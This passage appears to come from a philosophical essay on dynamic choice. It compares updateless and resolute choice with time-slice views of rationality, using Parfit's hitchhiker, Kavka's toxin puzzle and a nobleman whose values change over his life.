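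An agent loses more by freezing its utilities than by freezing its credences. An updateless agent with a fixed prior can still carry an umbrella after one forecast and leave it at home after another, because its policy specifies an action for each forecast. But an agent with frozen utilities ranks outcomes the same way whatever happens. If the nobleman's utilities are frozen at twenty, he will still be acting on his ideals from that age at sixty, even if they were immature.

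He could try to write exceptions into his plan, such as resolving to give the peasants the land unless he finds that owning it would ruin them. That exception covers a discovery about the world, and his youthful values already tell him how to respond to it. He could also resolve to follow any argument that would have convinced him at twenty, but somebody has to judge which arguments those are when he is sixty, and by then he may judge badly.

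A fixed prior has its own drawback, because the agent keeps accepting losses for the sake of possibilities it has ruled out. For example, it may refuse Omega's deal because it once thought it might meet No-mega instead. The agent may also have formed its prior as naively as the young nobleman formed his ideals. But an updateless agent can still act differently when the facts turn out differently, which an agent with frozen utilities can't do.

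### Keeping a resolution without a device

Binding devices cost money, and some philosophers think a rational person can often manage without them. In *Rethinking rational cooperation*, McClennen argues that the standard expected-utility model needs revising to allow for people's capacity to coordinate with their future selves by following plans they have deliberately adopted. This idea underlies resolute choice, which he had defended in his book *Rationality and Dynamic Choice*.

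*The feasibility of resolute choice* (1990), a chapter of the book, restates his main objection to consistent planners. They will sometimes pay an outsider a modest fee to act for them, though they would do better, whatever happened, by doing the same thing themselves. Suppose the hitchhiker can spend $500 on a device that will force her to pay the driver. She ends up with $998,500 if he takes her and −$500 if he doesn't. A resolute traveller ends up with $999,000 or $0, $500 more in each case.

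The chapter then gives his opponents' answer, that people can make resolutions but can't carry them out. A person chooses again at every later point, so someone who sets out to be resolute ends up behaving like someone who never looked ahead. If that is right, the resolute traveller's plan was never available, and the consistent planner can't be faulted for not following it.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, illustrates this disagreement. A billionaire will pay a person $1 million if at midnight she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that would make her ill for a day but do no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, before she would drink, and the rules forbid hypnotists and outside incentives. Since she will have no reason to drink once she has the money, she may be unable to form the intention. Gauthier and McClennen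 hold that drinking is rational if she did well to adopt the plan, so a rational person can form the intention and collect the million. Many people find it absurd to drink the toxin when the money is already in the bank.

Different forms of resoluteness also suit different cases. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks a planner should consider how she will see her choice when the plan is complete, and usually avoid changes she will then regret. A saver who keeps giving in to small indulgences will regret it when she retires, so she has a reason to stick to her plan. But the hitchhiker who refuses to pay ends up alive and $1,000 richer. She has nothing to regret, so Bratman's condition seems to give her no reason to pay.

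Gauthier's test for honouring an assurance works in almost the opposite way. Extended to commitments in general, it compares the first and last columns of the previous table. Under this test, the hitchhiker and the central bank should keep their word, but the discounter has no reason on day 10 to wait for the $150. The agent in counterfactual mugging may also refuse to pay after tails, whereas updateless choice requires paying.

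By the same test, the nobleman could keep a resolution to give nothing to either side. If he makes it at twenty and keeps it, he does better by his values at both ages than if he makes both gifts. So at sixty he has a reason to keep his money, even though he could gain 2 by giving to the right. He has no such reason to keep a resolution to fund only the left. This kind of coordination can settle a conflict between two sets of values when some plan is better by both. Parfit's original story may have no such plan, because the peasants either get the land or don't.

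### Why not just pay?

In a passage that DiGiovanni quotes, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a case for paying the driver. In the desert, he would want to set up a bomb that would blow off his arm in the city if he didn't pay. He asks why he shouldn't skip the trouble and expense of the bomb and just pay.

DiGiovanni replies with another story, in which the traveller's mother, who values her child's survival as much as the traveller does, finds the traveller and the driver in the city. The frail, harmless driver demands that the mother burn $5. Nobody would ask why she doesn't just burn it, because her child is already safe. The bomb gives the traveller in the city something to lose. Without the bomb, DiGiovanni thinks, the traveller has no more reason to pay than her mother has to burn the money.

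The story would be closer to the hitchhiker's if the driver had set out only because he foresaw that the mother would burn the $5. Mothers who would burn it would then usually get their children back, and other mothers usually wouldn't. Someone who thinks the traveller should pay will probably think this mother should burn the money too. The comparison explains DiGiovanni's position well, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone who already disagrees with it.

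### Only present decisions are options

Opponents of resolute choice need to explain why an earlier plan has no authority over the later self. Hedden starts by asking what a person's options are. He requires that she be able to take them, that she believe she can, and that two people with the same beliefs and desires have the same options.

Hedden argues that a person's options at any time are only the decisions she can make at that time. He gives the example of a hiker at a creek swollen by melting snow. She could get across but seriously doubts it, so it would be bizarre to call her irrational for looking for another crossing. A second hiker has exactly the same thoughts but really would fail to cross. If options depended on physical ability, we might have to say that the first hiker should wade in and the second should turn back, though nothing in their minds differs.

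The nobleman's two donations are then not an option at either age, so the pair can't be irrational beyond any irrationality in the decisions that led to it. According to Hedden, if the nobleman correctly believed at twenty that he would carry out whatever he decided, it was irrational to decide only on the first gift and leave the second open. He should have decided to fund the left and never the right. But if he believed this wrongly, or didn't believe it, each of his decisions can be rational, even though he ends up with −2.

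The same reasoning applies to the hitchhiker. If she thinks in the desert that she will stick to a decision to pay, she should make it. If she reconsiders in the city, the earlier decision is part of her past, and her options are to decide to pay or to decide not to. Hedden mentions a possible reply, close to McClennen's position, that being rational includes being able to bind oneself. On that view, a person who can't keep resolutions has a defect, though not necessarily in her preferences.

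Hedden does not accept bad results as evidence of irrationality. He cites research suggesting that people who overestimate their talents are happier and more successful. Someone might therefore reasonably wish to lose their accurate beliefs about their talents, but that doesn't make those beliefs irrational. Parfit made a similar point about being trustworthy.

### Shared values and separate evidence

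The nobleman's two selves are easy to see as two people because they want different things. DiGiovanni thinks the hitchhiker need not treat her earlier plan as her own, even though she wants the same things throughout, because her two selves have different evidence and neither has a standpoint that the other must accept. When the boxes are open, the later self also wants the million, but she can already see whether it is there. If she takes both boxes, DiGiovanni blames the earlier self for not binding her to take only one.

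In his view, forming an intention no more obliges her later self to follow it than announcing support for a social norm obliges other people to comply. He admits that people do get their future selves to do unwelcome things. Someone who works up the will to go to the gym finds it easier to exercise once there than to turn round, and someone who promises to keep a secret will feel guilty about telling it. But in these cases something at the later time makes complying attractive. He struggles to imagine resolving to leave the $1,000 and then feeling worse about taking both boxes once he sees them open.

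A defender of resolute choice could answer that DiGiovanni is describing his own psychology. Other people may find it natural to keep a resolution because they made it, and a driver who can detect this will give them a ride. DiGiovanni can accept that such people exist. He thinks that if the earlier self can bind the later one by resolving, it should, and that no special theory of updateless choice is then needed. He denies only that a later self who is still free to refuse has a reason to comply.

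### Requirements that apply over an interval

In *Time-Slice Rationality*, Hedden argues that what a person ought to believe at one time never directly depends on her attitudes at another. On his view, being rational means thinking sensibly given one's perspective, which consists of one's present mental state. He therefore rejects conditioning as a basic requirement, because it ties present credences to past ones, and would instead require that credences fit one's present evidence.

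Podgorski (2016), in *A Reply to the Synchronist*, accepts the point about perspective but thinks the conclusion repeats a mistake in Zeno's paradox of the arrow. The arrow does not change its place at any single instant, yet it moves. Similarly, nobody can disobey the order "Don't move!" at an instant, only over a stretch of time. We may be able to violate some requirements of reason only over time, too. Podgorski suggests that these requirements apply to processes such as reasoning, in which one mental state causes the next.

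Podgorski's main example concerns Minnie, who loves breaking her promises but superstitiously keeps any made on the thirteenth of the month. Today is the thirteenth, and she promises to come to a friend's party. The friend knows all this and starts to form a belief about whether she will come. This takes him a moment, and he forgets the date just as the belief forms. His evidence at that instant suggests that she won't come. Podgorski thinks the friend should still form the belief that she will, because his evidence supported it while he was reasoning.

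Hedden also argues from puzzles about identity. In one, a machine destroys a woman's body in New York and creates an exact copy of her in each of two other cities. We can use each copy's evidence to work out what she ought to believe without deciding whether either copy is the original woman, so he thinks the requirements of reason shouldn't mention personal identity. Podgorski answers that requirements on processes don't mention it either. They depend only on a chain of mental states in which each causes the next.

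If Podgorski is right, reason can make demands on people over time, but that does not settle whether paying the driver is one of them. His examples concern belief, and they cover only the brief interval in which a belief forms. Minnie's friend also loses evidence, whereas the hitchhiker gains some. Once in the city, the hitchhiker can think the matter through again from the start, using everything she knows, and conclude without making a mistake that she should keep the money. We could criticise her only if reason also required her to act in the city on her deliberation in the desert.

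DiGiovanni considers the related objection that some time always passes between forming an intention and acting on it. He answers that usually either nothing relevant changes in between or the intention already settles what happens, leaving nothing to decide. He could give the second answer about Minnie's friend, who was already going to form the belief, but not about the hitchhiker in the city, who has new information and still has a decision to make.

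### Why broken plans look irrational

Some sequences of choices look so foolish that they are puzzling if no requirement links a person's choices over time. Doody (2019) offers an explanation in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality* by comparing two game shows. In the first, a contestant slightly prefers a beach holiday to a skiing holiday and knows which box holds which. She puts a $50 voucher in the beach box, then changes her mind and takes the skiing holiday without the voucher. In the second, she slightly prefers a ranch holiday to a cruise and knows only that the ranch is in box B with probability 5/6. She puts the voucher in box B, learns that the ranch is in box A, and takes box A.

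Both contestants pass up $50 that they could have had with the holiday they chose. Most people would call the first contestant foolish and the second unlucky. But the first may also have made a sensible bet, since it was reasonable to put the voucher with the beach holiday if she thought her preference was at least as likely to last as to change. Doody attributes these different judgments to people's desire to tell flattering and believable stories about themselves. The first contestant could have hidden that anything had gone wrong by taking the beach holiday, but the second could not, because everyone could see that she had lost her bet.

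On this account, a person who wants to look steady has a present reason to stick to her plan, one that doesn't depend on any requirement over time. The discounter could likewise stick to his plan to take the $150 if taking the $100 would embarrass him enough. Doody doesn't claim to have shown that requirements over time don't exist. But he thinks we shouldn't fully trust our intuitions about imaginary creatures that care only about money, and the hitchhiker is very nearly such a creature.

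Much of the practical advice holds whichever side is right. DiGiovanni agrees that it could be worthwhile to convince oneself that updateless choice is rational before any predictor has made its forecast. He objects to applying the same reasoning when there was no earlier self who would have wanted to bind the later one. He also worries that people mistake their intentions for commitments. If a traveller stranded in the desert sincerely intends to pay for a ride but has not committed herself to paying, a driver who reads faces well enough will leave her there.
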